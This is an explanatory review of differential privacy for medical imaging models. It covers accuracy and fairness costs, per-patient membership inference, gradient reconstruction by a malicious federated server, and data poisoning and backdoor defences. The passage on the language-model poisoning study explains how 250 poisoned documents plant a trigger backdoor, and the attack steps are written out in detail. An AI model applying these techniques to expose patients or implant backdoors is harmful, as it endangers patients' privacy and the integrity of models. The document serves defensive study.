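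*Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports sensitivity for each finding. The model trained without privacy detected 86% of pneumonic infiltrates in the right lung, while the private model detected 81%. Out of 100 patients with that finding, the private model would therefore miss 19 instead of 14. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, was also lower, at 83% compared with 85%.

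The privacy guarantee does not cover the MIMIC-CXR patients, because the pretraining was not private. It also protects single images rather than patients, and the Aachen patients had an average of 4.3 images each. By the group privacy rule, a patient with four images has an epsilon of 1.16 when the stated value is 0.29, which is still a useful limit. At a stated value of 7.89, three images push delta above 1, and the rule gives no guarantee. A direct calculation for each patient might give a stronger guarantee, but the study does not report one. The CT guarantee does apply to patients, because each had one scan.

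Even for a single image, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that it was in the training data could in theory become 99.96% sure at an epsilon of 7.89, but only 57% sure at 0.29 (ignoring delta). So the X-ray model that loses 2 points has a weak guarantee against membership inference, and a strong guarantee comes with a loss of almost 7 points.

### Results by age, sex and disease

Clipping could be unfair to small groups of patients. If a disease is rare or looks different in one group, the model has to learn it from a few large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. The Aachen results show only part of the expected effect.

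| Group | No privacy | Epsilon 7.89 | Epsilon 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| 30 to 59 | 91.0% | 89.0% | 85.2% |
| 60 to 69 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| 70 to 79 | 88.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| 80 and over | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| Women | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.9% |
| Men | 89.5% | 87.1% | 82.7% |

Patients under 30 made up less than 3% of the training images but had the highest AUROC at every privacy budget. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients can hold still and breathe in fully, and have fewer other illnesses, but they did not test this explanation. At the strictest budget, AUROC fell by 5.2 points for patients under 30 and by 7.1 for those in their seventies, which widened the gap from 2.9 to 4.8 points. Women and men lost similar amounts.

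The paper measures fairness differently, as the gap in the share of correct predictions between a group and everyone else. By that measure, the disadvantage of patients over 80 was 2.7 percentage points without privacy and 1.6 at the strictest privacy budget, while the advantage of patients under 30 grew from 4.0 to 7.1. On this basis the paper concludes that private training largely did not make discrimination worse, though the AUROC figures are less reassuring for older patients.

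Among the diseases, congestion lost the most at an epsilon of 7.89 (3.8 points) and fluid around the right lung lost the least (1.6 points). The loss was almost uncorrelated with the number of training examples. It tended to be greater for findings on which the model already performed worse, but the correlation of 0.44 is weak evidence because it comes from only eight findings.

The gaps were larger on the smaller CT dataset. At an epsilon of 0.29, the model's accuracy was 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without private training. Results also varied widely between training runs at that epsilon.

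### Other private imaging models

The Aachen study's results are among the more favourable. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025 and concluded that imaging models often remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10 but lose substantial accuracy at about 1. Some of its accuracy figures are below, with the epsilon in brackets.

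| Images | No privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 93% | 85% (1) | 91% (10) |
| Brain MRI | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90% (10) |
| Brain MRI, federated | 88% | Not reported | 78% (5.6) |
| Chest CT | 99.5% | Not reported | 97.4% (8) |
| Skin photographs | 69% | 43% (3) | 61% (10) |

The review lists only five studies of fairness under differential privacy, three of them led by Tayebi Arasteh, who is also an author of the review. The evidence that private training treats patient groups fairly therefore comes largely from one research group. Another 2026 review, *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, cites losses of 5% to 10% at an epsilon of around 2 on complex or unbalanced datasets, and warns that accuracy can fall faster for the less common classes.

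Some published results look too good, such as those in *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*. Its COVID-19 detection model was 96.7% accurate without privacy and 98.7% accurate at an epsilon of 5. The private model also did better on the monkeypox and breast cancer datasets. Noise can reduce overfitting, but a gain on all three datasets suggests that the non-private model was poorly tuned. The drop to 93.1% at an epsilon of 1 is closer to what other studies found.

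Much of the work in 2026 has gone into pretraining, which reduces how much the model has to learn from private scans. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* compares five starting points for a private chest X-ray model. Pretraining on X-rays mattered more than the pretraining method. One of the five starting points was a model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD, an approach that would close the first gap in the Aachen guarantee. This model did better than generic pretraining in most of the private settings.

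A hospital also has to decide which public scans to use. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses 10% of the private training images to choose a mixture of public chest X-ray datasets, within the privacy budget, and the other 90% to train the final model. Pretraining on the chosen mixtures improved performance. The choice of network also matters. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a study of 110,525 radiographs from the PadChest collection, notes that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, tend to be unstable under DP-SGD.

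### Whether a very loose budget is enough

If a strict privacy budget makes a model unusable, a hospital might consider a very loose one. Ziller and colleagues tested such budgets in their 2024 paper, with epsilons of up to a trillion. They trained models on RadImageNet, a large set of radiology images; on 10,015 skin images, to classify whether the patient needed immediate treatment; and on CT scans, to outline the liver and any tumours. They used no pretraining.

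The study covered three attackers. The worst-case attacker can interfere with the training, has access to the dataset and only has to work out which image the model used. The relaxed attacker has nearly the same powers but does not know the target image in advance. The researchers calculated the highest possible success rate for these two. The realistic attacker is a malicious server in federated learning, which can redesign the network and choose the training settings but cannot see the hospitals' data. The researchers ran this third attack and counted an image as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

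The server adds a layer in front of the network. This layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a number called a bias. The gradient for the weight then equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by the pixel's value. If a hospital sends back gradients of 0.14 for the weight and 0.2 for the bias, the pixel was 0.14 ÷ 0.2 = 0.7. Clipping alone doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks both gradients in the same proportion. But if noise changes them to 0.24 and 0.1, the server calculates 2.4, which is brighter than white.

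The performance column gives Dice scores for the CT scans and the Matthews correlation coefficient for the other two tasks. Guessing gives a coefficient of about 0%, and a perfect model scores 100%.

| Task | Epsilon | Performance | Worst-case limit | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| | 10<sup>12</sup> | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
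| | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin images | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0% |
| | 10<sup>9</sup> | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver and tumour CT | 1 | Liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| | 8 | Liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| | 20 | Liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| | 10<sup>9</sup> | Liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
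| | No privacy | Liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The attack recovered every image when the model was trained without noise, and none at any of these budgets. At the largest budgets, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. The CT results cast doubt on the 2021 finding that a strict guarantee barely reduces accuracy in outlining the liver, because the liver score fell by more than half at an epsilon of 1. However, the scores are not directly comparable, since the later model also had to find tumours and the two teams trained their models differently.

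Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They argue that the membership inference attacker is mostly unrealistic, since someone who already holds a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model. They also argue that patients would probably worry more about someone reconstructing their images. Their malicious server was also stronger than most real attackers would be. A hospital that ran a simple check would notice the altered network. With the normal batch size on RadImageNet, the server recovered under 5% of the images even without noise.

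The argument about membership is weaker. Membership can reveal a diagnosis that is not visible in the scan the attacker already has, as in the earlier rare-disease example. The formal guarantee is meaningless at an epsilon of a billion, and some researchers consider even budgets of 8 to 32 too loose to mean anything. The experiment also did not include a membership attack.

The protection against reconstruction at these huge budgets has also only been shown empirically. On the CT scans it began to fail at an epsilon of 10<sup>15</sup>, where the attack recovered 39% of the images with an error of at most 10%. A better attack might succeed at a lower epsilon, just as a better attack broke InstaHide. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their result as permission to use any budget, and recommend a very large budget only where the alternative is no privacy protection at all.

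That advice is reasonable for a hospital whose main concern is that a server could rebuild its scans. For a large dataset, an epsilon of 8 is a middle course. At that setting, the worst-case attacker could provably reconstruct at most 0.04% of the RadImageNet images, and the model lost 3 points. With the same epsilon, the attacker could reconstruct up to 18% of the CT scans, so a small hospital would not get the same protection. If merely being in the dataset reveals a diagnosis, a hospital needs an epsilon near or below 1, and has to accept the loss of accuracy or find more data.

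### Scans used to calculate a radiation dose

Some models produce images that other calculations depend on. In radiotherapy, a planning program uses a CT scan to calculate how much radiation each part of the body will absorb. The program estimates how strongly tissue absorbs the beam from the scan's values, which are in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. A model that converts an MRI into a synthetic CT can spare the patient a separate CT scan, but the synthetic CT's voxels (three-dimensional pixels) need accurate values.

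In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked such a model. Four centres trained it together on brain scans, and a fifth provided an outside test, with 102 patients in all. The attacker was the server, which had the original scans and had to work out which centre had trained on them. It computed the gradient for each candidate scan and checked how closely that gradient matched each centre's update. The attack's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. An attempt to reconstruct the MRI scans from gradients produced only rough outlines of the head. However, this server had not altered the network, unlike the one in Ziller and colleagues' experiment.

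Raggio and colleagues argued, without testing differential privacy, that its noise is a particular problem for synthetic CT because the dose calculation depends on accurate Hounsfield values. A small change in a classifier's score does not matter if the score stays on the same side of the threshold, but every voxel error in a synthetic CT goes into the dose calculation. An image can also look normal when its values are slightly too high across a whole region, and routine checks may miss this. This is a good reason to test the noise carefully, but it does not show how large the errors would be. Even without added noise, the model's average error was between 69 and 119 Hounsfield units, depending on the centre.

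The closest evidence on the effect of DP-SGD comes from the study's poisoning test, which added noise to one centre's training scans. Replacing 10% of the signal at the largest centre with noise raised the average error at another centre from 119 to 135 units, and replacing 50% raised it to 229. Taking the median of the centres' updates instead of their average kept the error at that centre below 115 units in both cases. DP-SGD adds noise to clipped gradients instead of scans, so its effect could be smaller or larger.

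Instead of differential privacy, Raggio and colleagues used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the centres' updates. Image quality did not suffer, and the attack's AUROC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. An attacker who knew to reverse every guess would score 0.77 at the centre with the lowest value, so 0.23 is not close to random, although Raggio and colleagues describe the whole range that way. That centre had only 15 patients, however, and the result may be chance. Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model unchanged, so it does not protect patients from someone who attacks that model after its release.

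## Measuring leakage patient by patient

A privacy budget limits how much any record can leak, but it does not show how much a particular model leaks about each patient. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this by attacking diagnostic models one patient at a time. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, yet they identified some patients with near certainty.

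### The attack on one patient

The study used membership inference based on a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the same observation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the method. An attacker who holds a patient's scan and its correct diagnosis proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker gathers similar scans and trains many shadow models, half of them with the patient's scan and half without it.
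2. They run the scan through every shadow model and note $p$, the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis.
3. They convert each $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$. This stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, so that the results roughly follow a bell curve.
4. They fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the scan and another to those that did not.
5. They run the scan through the target model and check which curve makes its confidence more likely.

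Suppose the models trained without a patient's X-ray have an average converted score of 1, which is a confidence of 73%, and the models trained with it average 4, or 98%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's confidence is 98.9%, its score is 4.5, which is about 400 times as likely under the second curve as under the first. Unless the attacker already had strong reason to think the X-ray wasn't in the training data, they can conclude that it almost certainly was.

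The less the two curves overlap, the more exposed the patient is. Knolle and colleagues summarised this with a formula that Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) give in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2}}\right).$$

Here $m_1$ and $s_1$ are the average and standard deviation of the curve for models that trained on the scan, $m_0$ and $s_0$ are those for the other models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for diagnosis, but here it is the probability that a model trained on the scan is more confident about the scan than a model trained without it. The example patient has an AUC of 98.3%. If the attacker accepts one false alarm in 1,000, the attack detects this patient's membership 46% of the time.

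A second patient has an ordinary X-ray that is easy for every model. The averages are 3 without the scan and 3.1 with it, so the curves almost coincide. The AUC is 52.8%, and the attack detects membership 0.14% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

### Why an average hides the exposed patients

If 1% of the patients in a dataset resembled the first patient and the rest resembled the second, the average AUC would be 53.3%. A hospital that saw only this figure would probably conclude that its model was safe.

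An attack can also have good average accuracy and still be useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues tested the simple loss threshold on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates as most likely to be in the training set. They therefore recommend measuring the true positive rate, the share of members that an attack detects, at a very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack detected 8.4% of members and the loss threshold detected almost none.

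### Results from seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues' seven datasets included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. One contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

A South Korean newspaper report, Dong-Ilbo's *AI가 개인정보 유출… 또다른 통로될 수도* (2026), describes the design. For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient's data was used to train about 100 models and left out of the rest. The same 200 models provided the two curves for every patient, so the team did not have to train new models for each patient.

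On the skin dataset, increasing the model's size raised the share of patients whose membership the attack identified perfectly from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Diagnostic performance also improved with size, so a hospital that chooses the most accurate model may also be choosing the one that leaks most.

The team then examined the 1% of records most open to attack. In the emergency department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common in this group than in the whole dataset. If they made up 10% of the whole dataset, for example, they would make up about 23% of this group. Black patients were over-represented by 31% and patients with a cancer diagnosis by 18%. In other datasets, patients of the less common sex or with a less common imaging protocol were also over-represented.

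Knolle said in an interview published by laSexta (*La IA médica puede exponer la privacidad de pacientes con enfermedades raras*) that the team at first found no clear pattern among the highest-risk cases. The link to under-represented groups appeared only when they compared subgroups. Group membership therefore affects the likelihood of exposure but is a poor way to identify exposed individuals.

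### When membership reveals something

The attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record and enough computing power to train similar models. Ziller and colleagues considered such an attacker mostly unrealistic, because someone who already has the record has little left to learn. The Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that predicts from blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone does not show that the patient has cancer, but its presence in the training data strongly suggests that they do.

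The harm depends on who is in the dataset. Ben Glocker, a co-author of the study, said in an account by Ntumba for Imperial College London that membership may reveal little if the model trained on a broad population. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially with de-identified data. They are more concerned about attacks that succeed using information that identifies one person, such as a unique diagnosis. Knolle similarly holds that the hospital needs no further protection if an attacker could learn nothing sensitive.

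### How far to trust the estimates

Training every model on half of the same dataset can make patients look more exposed than they are. Any two models share many training records, so their confidences vary less than they would if each model had a fresh sample of patients. The bell curves become too narrow and overlap too little. Jälkö and colleagues show that the estimated variance may be only half the true value.

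For the first patient above, their simplest correction lowers the AUC from 98.3% to 93.3%, and detection at a 0.1% false positive rate from 46% to 17%. An AUC of 99.99% would fall only to about 99.6%, so the correction matters less for the most extreme cases. Jälkö and colleagues did not recalculate the clinical results, and this correction tended to be too large on one of their own datasets. They still consider Knolle and colleagues' AUC a practical way to identify individuals at high risk, because measuring rare false alarms for each patient takes far more models.

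In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that the attack was much weaker against models trained with standard methods to prevent overfitting. They used photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, not medical data. They also point out that most evaluations assume half the candidates are members, which makes a positive result look more reliable than it would usually be.

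Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If all 100 members were as exposed as the first patient, the attack would flag about 46 of them, along with about 10 non-members. If they all resembled the second patient, it would still flag about 10 non-members but probably no members.

Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the lists of records flagged at very low false positive rates changed considerably when they repeated the training. A hospital therefore cannot run the attack once, remove the patients on the list and assume that the rest are safe.

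### What differential privacy promises against this attack

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to say "this patient was in the training data". If the patient was in the data, the probability that training produces a model in $S$ is the true positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition therefore gives

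$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible delta, an epsilon of 1 limits detection to about 0.27%. This limit holds for every record, however unusual, and for attacks not yet invented. An audit with the likelihood-ratio attack does not guarantee a limit in either case.

The bound passes 100% at an epsilon of about 6.9 and reaches 298% at an epsilon of 8, so it no longer limits the detection rate. The attacker may still fail at these values, because one pair of epsilon and delta describes the protection only roughly. For a single result with just enough Gaussian noise for an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, an exact calculation limits detection to about 8%. The exact limit for a DP-SGD model depends on its noise, batch size and number of updates, so a developer with a loose privacy budget should calculate it and report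 it alongside epsilon.

### Protecting patients instead of images

Patients often contribute several similar records, and an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. The next table shows the limits on detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, calculated by applying the group privacy rule to a budget counted per image and ignoring delta.

| Epsilon per image | Patient with one image | Patient with four images |
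|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.74% | No limit |
| 8 | No limit | No limit |

The right-hand column roughly describes the average patient in the Aachen X-ray study, which counted its budget per image.

A developer can avoid this by making the patient the unit of protection. The training program picks random patients instead of random images, adds up the gradients from all of a chosen patient's images, and clips that sum to the limit $C$. Someone with ten X-rays then has no more influence on an update than someone with one. Keeping only one image per patient is simpler but wastes data.

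Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested the difference in a September 2026 follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They again trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, but used only each patient's earlier records. They then checked whether training on those records changed a model's predictions on the same patient's later records. They tested differential privacy on two electrocardiogram datasets, MIMIC-ECG and HEEDB.

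With per-record protection, training on a patient's data still measurably changed the predictions for a substantial share of records, even at an epsilon of 1. Knolle and colleagues say this matches the earlier study's results for membership inference under the same kind of protection. With per-patient protection, they found no affected later records in MIMIC-ECG at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100, and two at 1,000. In HEEDB, they found no affected records, earlier or later, at any epsilon.

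These results support counting per patient, but they do not show that an epsilon of 100 is safe. At an epsilon of 1,000, training still affected predictions on 74,070 of the earlier MIMIC-ECG records, the ones that a membership attack targets. The team also used the simpler method of keeping one record per patient, so the private models lost some of their accuracy because of the discarded data. Even per-patient protection can fail if the same person appears in a database under two identities, and relatives may have similar records.

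The follow-up also found that memorisation can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. In simulations without differential privacy, models were more likely to miss some new conditions in patients whose earlier, healthier records were in the training data. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the team had selected the later records to include more new conditions. But de-identification makes these patients hard to identify, so a hospital cannot easily avoid using the model on them.

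### Access control and the cost to exposed patients

Besides differential privacy, Knolle and colleagues recommend assessing the risk to individual patients before releasing a model and strictly controlling who can use it. Access control works best if it keeps untrusted users out. Limiting the number of queries does little, because the basic attack needs only one query to the target model per record. Hiding the confidence scores would block this attack, but other attacks use only the predicted label.

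DP-SGD adds its noise to the training updates, and the follow-up's private models performed worse on new patients as privacy became stricter. The Munich university's statement is therefore misleading on both counts when it describes differential privacy as small changes to the training data that do not affect the model's calculations.

That loss may fall on the people who most need the protection. Under-represented patients are easy to detect because their records are unusual. Clipping tends to reduce the influence of these records most, although the model needs them to diagnose similar patients. Carlini and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work by Feldman and others suggesting that the best possible accuracy may require some memorisation.

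The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. In the Aachen study, patients under 30 were the smallest age group but lost less accuracy than those in their seventies, so smaller groups do not always lose more. The follow-up did not compare patient groups, so it provides no evidence on whether those who gained the most privacy also lost the most accuracy. Leaving these patients unprotected could make their groups even rarer in future datasets, because, as Knolle and colleagues warn, people who expect both worse diagnoses and greater exposure may refuse to contribute their data.

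## Private training tested against poisoned data

Private training limits how much any single record can change a model, so it also limits the effect of a single poisoned record. By the group privacy rule, this protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds more poisoned records. Still, DP-SGD has stopped some attacks that are far too large for the theory to cover.

### The limit that theory provides

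Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) turned this argument into a bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training program, including the kind of noise it adds, but cannot predict the random numbers. The attacker may change, add or delete up to $k$ records.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to call one patient's tumour benign. A cost of zero or more measures how far a finished model is from that goal, and zero means complete success. Because private training is random, the attacker can only try to lower the average cost, $J$. If $D$ is the clean dataset and $\tilde D$ the poisoned one, pure differential privacy guarantees that

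$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\epsilon} J(D).$$

The proof uses the fact that the average cost equals the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability that the cost exceeds the threshold. Changing one record can reduce each of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so it can reduce the average cost by at most the same factor. Each further record changed can reduce it by up to another factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, as in the group privacy rule.

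If the average cost on clean data is 100, an attacker who poisons 10 records when epsilon is 0.1 can cut it by a factor of at most $e^1$, or about 2.7, so it stays above 36. With 250 poisoned records and an epsilon of 1, the factor is $e^{250}$, which is too large for the bound to limit the attacker in any useful way. Keeping the factor to 2.7 with 250 poisoned records would take an epsilon of 0.004, compared with 0.29 for the strictest budget in the Aachen X-ray study.

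DP-SGD has a delta above zero, and for that case Ma and colleagues proved a weaker bound. It requires the cost to have a maximum, $\bar C$:

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\epsilon}\left(J(D) + b\right) - b, \qquad b = \frac{\bar C \delta}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}.$$

Approximate differential privacy, which adds the parameter delta, can let an attacker reduce their cost to exactly zero, whereas pure differential privacy prevents this unless the cost was already zero. If delta is 0.00001 and the clean model is as far from the attacker's goal as possible, the lower bound on that cost reaches zero at 93 poisoned records for an epsilon of 0.1 and at 13 for an epsilon of 1.

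Ma and colleagues also attacked two older private training methods, which add noise either to the function that training minimises or to the finished parameters. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but did less damage than the bound allows. They concluded that differential privacy seems to protect better than the theory predicts, although a stronger attack might close part of the gap.

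### How many poisoned records an attack needs

Published attacks often use hundreds of records. The clearest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

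The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team fine-tuned existing models, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

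Abtahi and colleagues report that attacks on health care systems using 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically succeed at least 60% of the time. For radiology and pathology networks, they give a success rate of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images. However, the experiments behind those figures mostly used general image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet, with only some medical datasets. They base their claim that dataset size does not matter partly on Souly and colleagues, who tested only language models. A few hundred images is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a hospital, but it is not a well-measured threshold for scans.

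In one of the review's eight hypothetical scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to the million used to retrain a pneumonia detector, which then misses the disease in certain groups of patients. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice, but this is expert judgement, not based on an actual incident. They recommend checking incoming images and comparing the outputs of several models. Differential privacy is only one of several design measures in their plan.

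Even 100 poisoned images, the low end of their range, give a factor of about 4 trillion in the simple bound at the strictest Aachen budget, so only experiments can show whether DP-SGD protects against attacks of this size.

### What clipping does and what noise does

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) started from the gradients rather than the privacy guarantee. They found that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are longer than those from clean records and point in a different direction. DP-SGD shortens long gradients and adds noise, so they varied the shortening and the noise separately. They did not calculate an epsilon, and some of their settings gave no meaningful privacy.

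Their main test used the feature collision attack described earlier, in which the poisoned image's label looks correct. The attacker added a single poisoned record while the victim was retraining an existing model. The datasets were shopping records (Purchase-100), small pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

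| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | None | 46.6% | None |
| | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| | Clipping and noise | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| FashionMNIST | Clipping | 1.3% | 4% |
| | Clipping and noise | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 50.0% | None |
| | Clipping | 21.0% | 48% |
| | Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 15% |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single poisoned record, but it worked much less well when the attacker could add several. On Purchase-100, the attacker still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise cut the success rate to 7.1% but reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

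A rough calculation shows why the number of poisoned examples matters. Suppose a hospital trains on 150,000 scans in batches of about 150, makes 100,000 updates and uses a noise multiplier of 1. Each scan then takes part in about 100 updates. Clipping limits its contribution to $C$ per update, or about $100C$ in total. The noise in the same direction adds up to about $316C$, because random values partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. One poisoned scan therefore contributes less than the noise, but 250 of them could contribute $25{,}000C$, about 80 times the noise. This worst case assumes that every poisoned gradient stays at full length and points the same way throughout training.

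Hong and colleagues also tried to lower a model's overall accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to tell dresses from coats and added mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data. Clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise as well gave a worse result than clipping alone. Against a stronger attack devised by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping did not help, and a tight clipping limit increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues considered that attack unrealistic because 3,970 of its 4,320 poisoned records were the same image, and a check for duplicates would probably catch them.

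These attack tests did not include backdoors. In a separate analysis, the team pasted a small white square onto some of the clothing images and tracked the gradients. The poisoned gradients stood out early in training, but the difference faded as the model learned the square. Clipping may therefore have less effect on a backdoor than on an attack that contradicts the clean data.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) raised a broader objection in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*. The bound compares a private model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, and the two can be similar because both perform badly. A hospital choosing a defence needs to know whether private training does better than ordinary training, so Oprea and Jagielski compared those instead.

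The researchers replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of the record they wanted the model to get wrong. They then trained a simple classifier with a method that adds noise to the function being minimised, and measured its loss on the target record. A vulnerability score of 0 means the loss is as low as after ordinary training on clean data. A score of 1 means the defence does no better than ordinary training on the poisoned data.

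| Dataset | Epsilon | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.3 |
| | 1 | 95.7% | 2.0 |
| | 2 | 97.5% | 1.2 |
| MNIST digits, 3 or 5 | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 |
| | 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 |
| | 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 |

Accuracy without privacy was 100% on both datasets. Private training made the typical target more vulnerable in every row, and a stricter privacy budget increased the vulnerability further. The highest scores somewhat exaggerate the problem because they include errors caused by the privacy noise itself, and because they are divided by the damage that poisoning does to an ordinary model, which is likely to be small on a dataset as large as MNIST. Errors caused by noise still do harm, however, for example when a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The records most easily damaged by poisoning were also the ones that private models most often got wrong, with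 a correlation of −0.83 on MNIST and −0.96 on the synthetic data.

Oprea and Jagielski then tried clipping without noise on MNIST. At the three looser clipping limits, it beat ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases. At the tightest limit, the median vulnerability was 5.7. They suggested that clipping explains the earlier success of Hong and colleagues. Their experiments show that a privacy guarantee alone does not defend against poisoning. However, they tested noise and clipping separately, so the results do not show how well the two work together in full DP-SGD.

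### Tests on backdoors

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested full DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They pasted a 4 × 4 pixel patch, the trigger, onto half the images in one class and changed those images' labels to another class. This altered about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the trigger worked 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST, while accuracy on clean images was 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on MNIST.

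They also tried a less conspicuous attack that altered at most 10% of the class, or about 500 CIFAR-10 images. At an epsilon of 1, DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to almost nothing but lowered accuracy by about 10%. At an epsilon of 2, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.7%, 2.6 points below the undefended model. The protection measured was well beyond what the theory guarantees, because the theoretical bound gives no useful limit for 500 records at either epsilon.

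With the clipping limit fixed, more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. Changing the clipping limit had less predictable effects. In one set-up that combined slow learning, strong noise and tight clipping, the backdoor was more effective than expected. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could hardly learn the ordinary images but still picked up the trigger, which looked the same every time. A similar failure would be serious in a hospital, where a model could learn a bright square used as a trigger much more easily than the faint nodules it is meant to detect.

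To compare the methods, Razmi and colleagues chose settings that had already given high accuracy and low attack success. A hospital cannot tune its defence this way because it does not know what trigger an attacker will use, so its results may be worse.

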